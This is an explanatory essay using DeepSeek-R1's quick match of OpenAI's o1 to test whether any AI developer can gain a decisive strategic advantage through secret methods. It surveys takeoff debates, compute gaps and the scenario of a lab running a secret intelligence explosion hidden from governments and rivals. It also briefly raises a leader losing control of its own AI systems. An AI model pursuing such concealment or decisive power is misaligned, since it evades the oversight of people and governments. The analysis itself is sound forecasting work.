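# Does the fast copying of reasoning models show that no AI developer can keep a decisive lead through algorithmic secrets?

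## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1, and what a decisive advantage would be

Reasoning models are large language models that learn, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept the training method to itself. About four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, a model with similar scores on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a paper on how it was trained.

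R1 has become a test case in a dispute over whether one AI developer could pull far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Some people think one could, for example by finding a better method of building AI and keeping it secret. Others take R1 as evidence that rivals will always rediscover or pick up such methods too quickly for this to work. How strong that evidence is depends on what DeepSeek matched and when, and on how large a lead must be to count as decisive.

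### What o1 did that earlier models did not

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and an ordinary one starts its answer immediately. In 2022 researchers found that adding "think step by step" to a prompt improved the answers to hard questions, because the model could build on its own intermediate text, much as a student uses scrap paper. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

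OpenAI moved the trick from the prompt into the training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the model produces and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can simply be whether the final answer is right. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break a difficult step into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing.

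The gains were large where answers are easy to check. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o (OpenAI's existing general model) solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt. o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI was still preparing for release, solved 74.4%. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1,258 and o1 1,673. Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

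o1 also gave developers a new way to turn compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) into ability. Until then, they had mostly made models stronger by pretraining larger ones on more text. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Its AIME score rose to 83% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, and to 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 and used a learned scoring function to choose among them.

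### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI published the results and two plots of accuracy rising with compute, but said almost nothing about the method beyond the phrase "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm". It did not describe the training problems, the rule for rewarding answers or the amount of computing involved. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed o1 users a summary written by the model. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation. Hiding the reasoning helps commercially because a rival that can read it in full can train its own model on it, a practice called distillation.

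Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in the newsletter post *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025) that the field had lacked a founding paper and had been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts". One open question was whether o1 explicitly searched over many possible lines of reasoning while it worked. Lambert concluded that it did not, and that its new behaviour came from applying a great deal of reinforcement learning to an otherwise normal language model.

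So the method was only partly secret from the start. Anyone who read the September post knew that it worked, roughly how well, and that it centred on reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

### The sequence of releases

DeepSeek first responded to o1 with a preview called R1-Lite on its chat website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, showed the model's full reasoning and promised open models later. In January, DeepSeek (2025) released the finished R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a technical report, under a licence that lets others sell products built on the model and distil from it.

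After o1 and before DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1 (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, Fortune). OpenAI's chief executive and its head of research presented o3's test results with the organisation behind one of the tests (ARC Prize, 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). OpenAI (2025) released o3 to the public the following spring, alongside a smaller model, o4-mini.

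| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens the R1-Lite preview to the public | 69 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with open weights and a paper | 130 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 216 |

### How long the copying took

Replication lag is the time between one developer showing a capability and another matching it. The usual figure is 130 days, from o1-preview to R1, but both the start and end dates are debatable.

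The lag is 69 days if the November preview, R1-Lite, counts as a match for o1-preview. R1-Lite beat o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME (52.5% to 44.6%) and MATH (91.6% to 85.5%). But it trailed on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the coding test LiveCodeBench and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So 69 days is the lag for competition mathematics, and the lag for reasoning in general was longer.

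The lag is also shorter if counted from the release of the full o1, which DeepSeek compared with R1. Brain Drip's *OpenAI o1*, a set of unsigned course notes, dates that release to 5 December 2024, only 46 days before R1. But this count makes DeepSeek look faster than it was, because OpenAI had published the full o1's scores in September, on the same day as the preview. Rivals therefore knew which scores to match for the whole 130 days.

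The lag would be longer if measured from when OpenAI first had a working reasoning model, which must have been before it announced one, but its post does not give the date. DeepSeek likewise had R1 for some time before publishing it. These delays matter for the clock-time lead, meaning how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. OpenAI had already shown o3 by the time R1 appeared, so R1 caught up with where OpenAI had been in the autumn. But R1 was available to the public 86 days before o3.

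For most purposes, 130 days is still the best single measure of the gap. It runs from when the rest of the world learned that a model like o1 could be built to the release of DeepSeek-R1, which came close to o1 on more than mathematics.

### How close R1 came

DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 scored higher than o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%) and the 500-problem version of MATH (97.3% to 96.4%), but lower on the hardest GPQA questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and in Codeforces rating (2,029 to 2,061). DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took the o1 numbers from OpenAI's official reports, so it did not test the two models under the same conditions.

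The match was also uneven, with o1 well ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (47.0% against 30.1%), and on Aider, a code-editing test (61.7% against 53.3%). DeepSeek attributed R1's weaker results in practical software engineering to how little training data of that kind it had used so far. Lambert, writing for Interconnects, thought R1 was "in the ballpark" after his first conversations with it, but said that he would choose OpenAI's model if he had to pick the better one, and that it would take a lot of work to be confident how close the two were. "Comparable" is a fair word for R1, but the two models' scores are closest on mathematics and contest programming, where a computer can check the answers.

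### Algorithmic secrets, and what they are not

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished training method, design choice or finding that gives more capability from the same compute. If a developer finds a way to reach a given score with half the usual compute, the finding is worth about as much to it as a second data centre of the same size, until others learn it. The details of how OpenAI trained o1 were such a secret.

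People often confuse a developer's methods with its other valuable assets, such as model weights and compute. Weights are the numbers that training produces, about 671 billion of them in R1's case. A thief who stole a model's weights could run it the next day, given the hardware, but would not learn how to train a better one. Someone who learned only the method could in principle build the model and its successors, but would have to pay for every training run. Compute is physical, so a rival can buy or rent chips but cannot get them from a leak or a paper.

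Training data is the hardest to classify. A particular collection of problems with checkable answers is an asset rather than an idea, and a competitor has to assemble its own. Knowing which problems to collect and how to turn them into a useful reward is much closer to an algorithmic secret. Lambert called the reward setup and the data the key to this sort of training, and said that others could replace many of the smaller details.

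DeepSeek released R1's weights and outlined its method, but it did not publish the training data, and Interconnects found the paper thin on how DeepSeek weighted its rewards and on the software that ran the reinforcement learning. A laboratory that wanted to use R1 needed only enough hardware to run it. One that wanted to train an equivalent from scratch still had to find the data, build the software and pay for the compute. OpenAI has never released o1's weights. When people say that DeepSeek "copied" o1, they mean that it reached similar results by a method it worked out itself and then described publicly.

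### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "decisive strategic advantage" its standard meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered whether one AI project could get so far ahead of all the others that it could impose its goals on the whole world. He meant a superiority in technology and other resources sufficient for "complete world domination". A project with this advantage could dominate every rival, including governments, whether or not it chose to.

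*Decisive strategic advantage*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum, adds that such an advantage is relative to its time and requires more than the ability to threaten destruction. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, and a country may be able to devastate its enemies and still be open to attack itself.

A commercial lead is much smaller than a decisive advantage. Before R1, OpenAI could charge $60 per million output tokens for o1, and Lambert suspected that part of the price came from o1 being the only such model on the market. DeepSeek offered R1 at $2.19. Losing that pricing power hurts a company, but it has little to do with anyone's ability to dominate the world.

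A rough calculation shows the distance between the two. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, where participants argued over an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would bring the team to ten trillion dollars, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out would still be a modest fraction of total output. He added that a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

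Another participant thought the bar was too high, because a project might need to overpower only a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano doubted this. AI seemed to him better suited to productive work than to war, and he thought governments would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm plunder them. He did allow that a company could get ahead faster if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on earth. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then end up with 90% of them, though he thought this was not too likely and expected that people would see it coming.

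These figures are guesses from more than a decade ago, but even if they were corrected within reason, a few months' lead on exam questions would fall far short of them. In September 2024 OpenAI had a technical and commercial lead, which R1 ended, but not a decisive strategic advantage. Any lesson about decisive leads is therefore an extrapolation that assumes a much larger secret would spread in much the same way.

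If AI progress is continuous, capability grows through many modest improvements, so rivals always have systems nearly as good as the leader's, and a head start of a few months brings little more than extra sales. But if progress is discontinuous, a single discovery could put its owner far ahead of everyone else within weeks, and a few months might be long enough to gain a decisive advantage.

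## The argument that no developer can keep a decisive algorithmic lead

The case against decisive leads starts from what happened to o1 and generalises. In full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. o1 was a real advance over earlier language models.
2. OpenAI kept its training method secret.
3. A rival matched o1 within months anyway.
4. Later algorithmic advances will resemble o1 in whatever made it quick to match.
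5. A lead of a few months is too short to be decisive.

Conclusion: no developer can keep a decisive lead through algorithmic secrets.

Premises 1 to 3 are observations and hold up well, although OpenAI's announcement revealed the broad idea and R1 came closest to o1 in mathematics and contest programming. Premises 4 and 5 are extrapolations. Premise 4 generalises from one case to every future discovery. Premise 5 is a judgement about how much power a short head start would bring, and nobody has yet seen a head start in AI that mattered on that scale. The conclusion follows from the five premises, so the dispute is about whether the last two are true.

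### The older form of the argument

The idea that AI innovations leak too fast for any developer to gain a decisive lead is much older than reasoning models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in the later review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), meaning one that took weeks or hours and happened inside one project.

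Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which pioneered the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to improve them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool takes "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

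Hanson also argued that information leaks narrow the best competitor's lead because rivals copy whatever works best, and that shared standards make leaked information easier to use. In his account, the lead widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked more easily.

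Yudkowsky agreed with the listed factors but put most weight on cumulative advantage and on how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He also doubted that AI projects could learn much from each other. He said that if two AIs with different designs each form a concept of an apple, they have effectively written their thoughts in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, and that loners rarely beat groups that share standards. By the end, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how much an AI's basic architecture matters and how quickly anyone can find new insights about it.

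According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of gradual progress, with a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that a weak version of a technology is easier to build than a strong one, and that a somewhat weaker general AI would have almost as much impact as a stronger one. The first very powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that slightly weaker systems had already transformed, and its owner would face rivals who had those weaker systems.

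The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) summarised the usual argument for this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, before arguing against it. Its proponents say that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect discoveries to spread through trade and theft, other projects to have AI that is "only slightly less powerful", and coalitions to form against the leader. Kokotajlo reported that they often cite Christiano, but the wording is Kokotajlo's paraphrase.

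In replies to that post, Christiano also argued that a company that lets others pay to use its technology can spend the money on developing more, while one that hoards its technology gives up that income and falls behind in compute and eventually in ideas too. In his view, a firm with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of world spending, so it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. He accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and expected this to take less time as progress sped up, so his scepticism was mostly about companies. Another participant pointed out that a company can sometimes sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

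### Writers who cite R1

Several writers have treated R1 as new evidence for this older view, though their claims differ. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most detailed account a week after R1's release. In *Import AI 397*, Clark (2025) wrote that R1 roughly matched o1 and cast doubt on the idea that Western companies were far ahead of Chinese ones. He read DeepSeek's paper closely and found nothing in it very complicated. DeepSeek had taken a strong existing model, built sensible software for reinforcement learning, and run it.

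Clark thought the most overlooked part was that DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 samples of questions, reasoning and answers, and trained existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. Those models became strong reasoners without a large reinforcement-learning run of their own. Clark wrote that controls that relied on hiding a model's chain of thought had therefore become "moot", since anyone could now generate such samples from R1.

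This is close to the exchange that Yudkowsky had thought too difficult. A skill moved from one company's model to other companies' models through ordinary text. Hanson's prediction that designs would converge looks better on this point. But Clark's argument depends on DeepSeek having published R1, so it shows only that an ability spreads quickly once someone releases it in full, not that every secret gets out.

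Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, came closer to the full conclusion in The Spectator. He described DeepSeek's model as a collection of engineering tricks with no "secret sauce", and said that American innovations would reach other countries after only a few months. Any AI "lead" would be a "fleeting illusion", he wrote, unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. Leahy was arguing for such restrictions, so he presumably thought they could slow the spread.

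Others support only part of the argument. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, wrote that R1 performed about as well as o1 at a small fraction of the price. This supports premise 3 (that a rival matched o1 quickly) but is weak evidence about future secrets. In a forum discussion of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, one participant judged that the evidence so far weighed against secrecy. They expected strong competition to lower the value of a small lead in intelligence, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, but added that the situation could change quickly.

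### Why secrets might not keep

To get from R1 to future advances, the argument needs reasons why o1's method spread that would apply to other methods too.

One reason an algorithmic lead is hard to keep is that researchers change jobs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observed that talent still moves between leading laboratories and between countries. An engineer who leaves may have to return every document, but will still remember which approaches worked and which failed. A rival who hires that engineer can avoid repeating the failures.

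Preventing leaks would not stop others from making the same discoveries. In a statement quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), had already explained why this should be common. Breakthroughs draw on scientific knowledge that many teams share, so several teams are often in a position to make the next one. Wu granted Bostrom's point that a project staffed by AIs might have no disloyal employees to leak its secrets, but replied that rivals who develop their own methods do not need a leak.

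Rivals also search faster once they know that something works. Suppose a laboratory has twenty plausible ideas, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. The laboratory will need ten and a half months on average to find the right one. A competitor that learns which idea worked needs one month, and one that learns only enough to cut the list to four needs two and a half months on average. OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped rivals in this way, so they could put people and compute into reinforcement learning with much less risk of wasting them.

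On this view, both simple and complicated advances seem hard to monopolise. If an advance is one simple idea, other experts working from the same published research are probably close to it. If it consists of thousands of small improvements, no single team is likely to find most of them, by Hanson's reasoning. This argument's weak point is its assumption that those small improvements build up across the whole field. If a company makes thousands of them internally and publishes none, an outsider would have to rediscover a great deal, and a one-line announcement would not help much.

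### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who works on the economics of AI, has argued that a follower might not need to rediscover the leader's methods. He was responding to the idea, which he associated with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that self-improving AI could lock in an American lead over China.

Suppose a leading company builds model A, uses A to do the research that produces model B, and uses B to produce model C. It then sells access to C. A follower can buy that access and use C to design model D. Because the follower did not have to develop A or B, it has spent far less on research, and Whitfill concluded that it could take the lead.

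Unlike in distillation, the follower here uses the leader's model as a researcher, so it would benefit from the secrets behind A and B even if they never leaked. If C is good enough at research to invent the next method, it may also be able to reinvent the earlier ones.

Even so, the claim that the follower would end up ahead seems too strong. The leader has C first, along with the records of how it was made, and can run as many copies as its computers allow at cost. More plausibly, the follower would nearly match the leader at a much lower cost, which would still make a decisive lead harder to build. The argument also assumes that the follower has enough compute to train D and that the leader can't stop it from using C to do so. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that a company could enforce a ban on such use, legally or technically.

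People who replied to Whitfill mostly suggested ways around the problem. A company could use its best model internally and sell a weaker one, or sell only narrow tools and finished products. If running AI researchers takes a lot of compute, it could also limit how much outsiders may use. One reply noted that none of this would stop someone who stole the model's weights.

### When a slightly weaker rival is strong enough

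The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason why followers might not need to catch up. They argue against the view that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing usually assume that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The argument starts from a model of AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level N, AI gives its owner power over everyone with weaker AI, including rivals at level N−1. But perhaps no single step is decisive. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. If so, a secret that puts its owner one or two levels ahead will not be decisive, however well the owner keeps it.

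They offer a military reason for thinking the gap must be large. Military strength may depend mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly better AI turns into more weapons. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate. Wu reached a similar conclusion by arguing that a rival needs only enough technology to block conquest, which usually takes less time to acquire than the means to conquer. Wu's example was the early American nuclear monopoly, which did not give the United States control of the world.

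Rivals could also attack the lead directly. A state that feared subjugation might steal model weights, or sabotage or even bomb a data centre. Stolen weights let a thief catch up for a while, but the thief does not learn how to build the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that algorithmic improvements, unlike a lead in compute, do not depend on large clusters of computers in known places, so sabotage could delay them but probably not stop them for good.

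The obvious objection is that AI might start improving itself so quickly that the leader jumps from level 15 to level 30 before anyone can react. The two philosophers accept that more efficient algorithms could lead to still more efficient ones, and so to a substantial lead. They answer that such rapid change would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. That is a good reason not to race, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could pull ahead, because a lucky or careful leader might keep control. The philosophers call none of their considerations conclusive.

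### The two premises in dispute

Opponents of the argument generally accept that o1 was copied quickly but dispute the extrapolations from it. Some reject premise 4, that later advances will resemble o1, because o1 was a simple method that OpenAI had announced publicly. Others reject premise 5, that a lead of a few months is too short to be decisive. Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a gradual but very fast takeoff. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are about 0.36 years, near the low end of that range.

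## Two replies: the frontier moved on, and later advances may never be released

Critics have two replies to premise 4, the claim that later advances will resemble o1. Some say that by the time DeepSeek copied the first and easiest step of a new method, OpenAI had already taken the next one. Others say that DeepSeek could follow o1 only because OpenAI had shown it to the public, and that a laboratory whose AI makes its discoveries might not show them to anyone.

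### A model that trains its successor

In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who has written for years about how AI improves with scale, argued in a forum comment that much of o1's value lay in making training data for the next model. Gwern thought most discussions had missed this by judging o1 as a product.

The process he described starts with o1 attempting a hard problem many times. Most attempts fail, but when one reaches the right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and keep a short, clean solution. A model trained on many such solutions learns to go straight to answers that o1 found only after a long search. It can then solve harder problems with the same effort, and its solutions become training data for the next model. Gwern thought this process explained the progress from GPT-4o to o1-preview, then to o1-pro (a version that spends more compute on each answer)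 and o3.

Gwern borrowed part of the reasoning from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who had pointed out that a model that searches for even a short time can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. A developer can therefore use search to collect better answers than it could otherwise get, and train on them. Gwern called this training on data from "an advanced model from the future". He thought that searching for longer soon stops helping unless the developer also uses the results to build a smarter model.

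The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the method. DeepMind began with a network that suggested moves without searching ahead, and had it play 25,000 games against itself while searching thousands of positions before each move, which made its play much stronger. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it played better without searching, and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, at an estimated rating of 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

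If reasoning models improve in this way, the developer has less reason to sell its best one. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro instead of spending the compute on training o3. A model that costs a thousand times more than usual to run is a poor product, but the developer can keep it private and distil it into a cheaper model to sell later, so outsiders might never see the models in between.

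The evidence that companies were already doing this is mixed. Gwern believed that Anthropic had kept a large model private and distilled it into "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", users' nickname for an autumn 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later that month Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He said that training took place 9 to 12 months earlier, so his denial may not cover the update. OpenAI later gave clearer evidence of using one model to train the next. In its launch broadcast for GPT-5, *OpenAI launches HIGHLY anticipated GPT-5 model as AI race ramps up* (2025), a presenter said that the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" for the new model. But OpenAI had released o3 four months before, so a company can use a model to train its successor and also sell it.

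Go also has a rule that settles who won, which most work lacks. Gwern doubted that o1's method would carry over well to tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, and thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how far its gains would generalise. Forethought adds that the cycle might stall early, take too long per step or need ever larger models. After heated responses, Gwern edited his comment to say that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He was trying to explain why its staff sounded so optimistic, and he allowed that o1 might be a one-time trick that raised test scores before progress returned to normal.

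### Why followers might fall behind again

Another participant asked Gwern whether rival laboratories, poached staff and spies would soon spread OpenAI's methods. He agreed that the secrets "cannot be kept", although he suspected that only DeepSeek, of the many claimed imitators, had really reproduced o1. He argued that "scaling was never a secret" and that a follower that knows the method still has to pay for the compute. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was putting $80 billion into AI data centres that year, while DeepSeek's published cost for its main training run was about $6 million. Gwern expected the gap to matter even more once AI research could pay for its own computers.

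This concedes the original argument's conclusion as worded. If Gwern is right, no developer can keep a decisive lead through algorithmic secrets, but one might still build such a lead through compute. R1 would then be evidence about how fast ideas spread, not about whether any developer can pull ahead.

Amodei explained why a compute gap might not have shown up yet. He distinguished the usual course of AI progress from the start of a new method. To illustrate the usual course, he imagined a coding test on which a model that cost $1 million to train solves 20% of the tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Companies also keep finding tricks that make training more efficient, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and they spend the savings on training better models.

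On Amodei's illustrative curve, a trick that halves the cost of training adds about six percentage points at any budget. If the trick leaks, a company spending $100 million and one spending $1 million both gain six points, so they stay 40 points apart. To catch up, the smaller company would need a hundredfold efficiency gain that its rival lacked.

A new method is different at the start because nobody has spent much on it yet. Amodei wrote that companies were spending so little on the reinforcement-learning stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Any developer with a strong pretrained model could afford that, and DeepSeek already had one, V3, which he considered more impressive than R1. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models. He expected that to "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on this stage rose to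 hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down R1. His prediction can still be checked against later models, starting with how long o3 kept its lead. The figures in his essay also make DeepSeek look less like an underdog than Gwern's comparison does. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He expected export controls to widen that gap greatly in the next generation of data centres.

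Even if Amodei was right, his argument does not imply a single winner. He expected several American companies to have the millions of chips needed for AI smarter than almost all humans. A lead based on compute would belong to the United States and its allies, whose companies would still compete with each other. He thought such a lead might last, though, because AI systems can help build better ones.

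### Why a laboratory might stop releasing its best work

DeepSeek matched o1 130 days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to announce the model, but a laboratory that gets most of its new ideas from its own AI might not. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, the 2025 forum post mentioned earlier, discusses an extreme version of this, in which one company might go through an intelligence explosion without the rest of the world finding out. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every important field.

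*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* begins with the reasons a company might keep its advances secret. A company that wants its best models mainly as researchers has less need to sell them to millions of people. Announcing a breakthrough might make competitors race harder, or lead a government to slow the work, shut it down or take it over. The government might instead want the model for national security, and large military projects are usually secret. A rival state that stole a model able to do AI research could also catch up quickly if it had the compute to run it, so the company would tighten its security and probably say less.

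The writer accepted that companies' internal models were rarely much better than their public ones at the time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment (a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them), nevertheless predicts that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that companies usually announce a capability about three to nine months after developing it, though this figure is a guess. If it held for o1, adding it to the 130-day public gap would mean that DeepSeek reached the same point roughly 7 to 13 months after OpenAI.

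Secrecy faces several practical obstacles. To make a model more powerful, companies might need to learn from how customers use it, and they would then have to keep releasing new ones. Selling a weaker model would give them some of this information, but it would not show how people use the newest one.

Funding is another obstacle, because investors like to see users and revenue. The post's central estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, with a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors could plausibly cover the lower half of the central estimate, since the Channel Tunnel cost its private backers about $21 billion in today's money and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could make up some of the rest by selling weaker models, or by giving limited access to a few firms in fields such as quantitative finance, where clever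 work is very profitable.

Data centres are too large to hide, but outsiders can tell little about what is running inside them. The writer expected companies to build most of them before the explosion began, and pointed out that one serving weak public models looks much like one running AI researchers. An observer might notice that a company had far more compute than its public products needed, but only by knowing how much those products used.

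Employees could leak the news, and the risk grows as more people know. The writer replies that AI workers could replace much of the staff and are easier to monitor than people. Leakers might also struggle to be believed, since exaggerated claims about AI are common. Foreign spying is a more serious threat to secrecy. AI Futures Project expects China to find out anyway, and notes that the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. It also doubts that announcements make rivals race much harder, since they are already going about as fast as they can, which weakens one motive for secrecy.

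The post describes a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". That seems fair for total secrecy, but a laboratory could leave its rivals behind with much less secrecy. It could announce a much larger advance than o1, withhold the method as OpenAI did, and also keep the model for itself. Rivals would know that something had worked, but they could not test the model or train on its outputs. Visible data centres and a leaked rumour would not give them that access.

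### Why the replies can fail separately

The two replies depend on different facts. If extra spending on reinforcement learning soon brings little improvement, so that a small follower needs only a few months to match any model it has seen, Gwern and Amodei would be wrong about the compute gap. But a laboratory could still keep secret a discovery made by its own AI, and followers would have nothing to match.

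Even if secrecy proves impossible because staff talk, spies succeed and investors insist on new products, followers who quickly learn every method would still fall behind if using it took a $10 billion training run. A lack of compute could also hold back someone who stole the model itself. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of the essay, one participant objected that China and others could steal the first models smarter than almost all humans almost immediately, but allowed that a thief might not have enough compute to run them at a competitive scale.

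The replies can also strengthen each other. If the best use of a model is to train the next one, as Gwern argued, then a company has a reason to keep it private even if it doesn't fear rivals or governments. The original argument is safest if both replies fail, meaning that advances keep becoming public quickly and copying them stays cheap.

### The questions that divide the two sides

Most of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

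1. How does a lead change when progress speeds up? If research went ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now, but followers might speed up too.
2. How much of OpenAI's work did DeepSeek have to reproduce? If a simple recipe was enough, R1 says little about advances that depend on a great deal of unpublished know-how.
3. Did o3 and the models after it stay ahead of the followers? Gwern and Amodei both expected the gap to reopen.
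4. How much cheaper is following than leading, and does that remain true when a single training run costs billions of dollars?
5. What did followers get from the release of o1? They may have needed only the news that it worked, or they may have depended on published details and on the outputs of models they could use.
6. How long did developers of earlier secret technologies stay ahead, and did rivals usually catch up by spying or by making the same discovery themselves?
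7. Can AI systems keep improving AI research without much more compute? If not, even a laboratory that tells nobody anything will have to wait for new data centres.
8. Can a company stop its methods from leaking once AI systems do most of the research, when it could not reliably do so with human staff?

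## How a lead grows or shrinks when progress speeds up

Premise 5 of the argument against decisive leads is that a few months will always be too short a lead. Whether this is true depends on how much progress the leader can make in those months once research speeds up, and on whether followers speed up too. Kokotajlo built a simple model of this in 2019 and later decided he had got an important part of it wrong.

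### Publishing ideas or hoarding them

Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would change the world gradually, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

His opponents objected that one project would first have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. The model was his answer. In it, many projects look for ideas, and a project that finds one can publish it or hoard it. Every project can use all the published ideas plus the ones it has hoarded. Other projects can still discover a hoarded idea for themselves. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones.

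Suppose outsiders publish 90 ideas a year, while the leading project finds 10 that it keeps secret and its nearest rival finds 8 that it keeps secret. After a year the leader can use 100 new ideas and the rival 98. The leader is ahead although it found only about a tenth of the ideas, and its lead grows because it always has slightly more ideas to work with.

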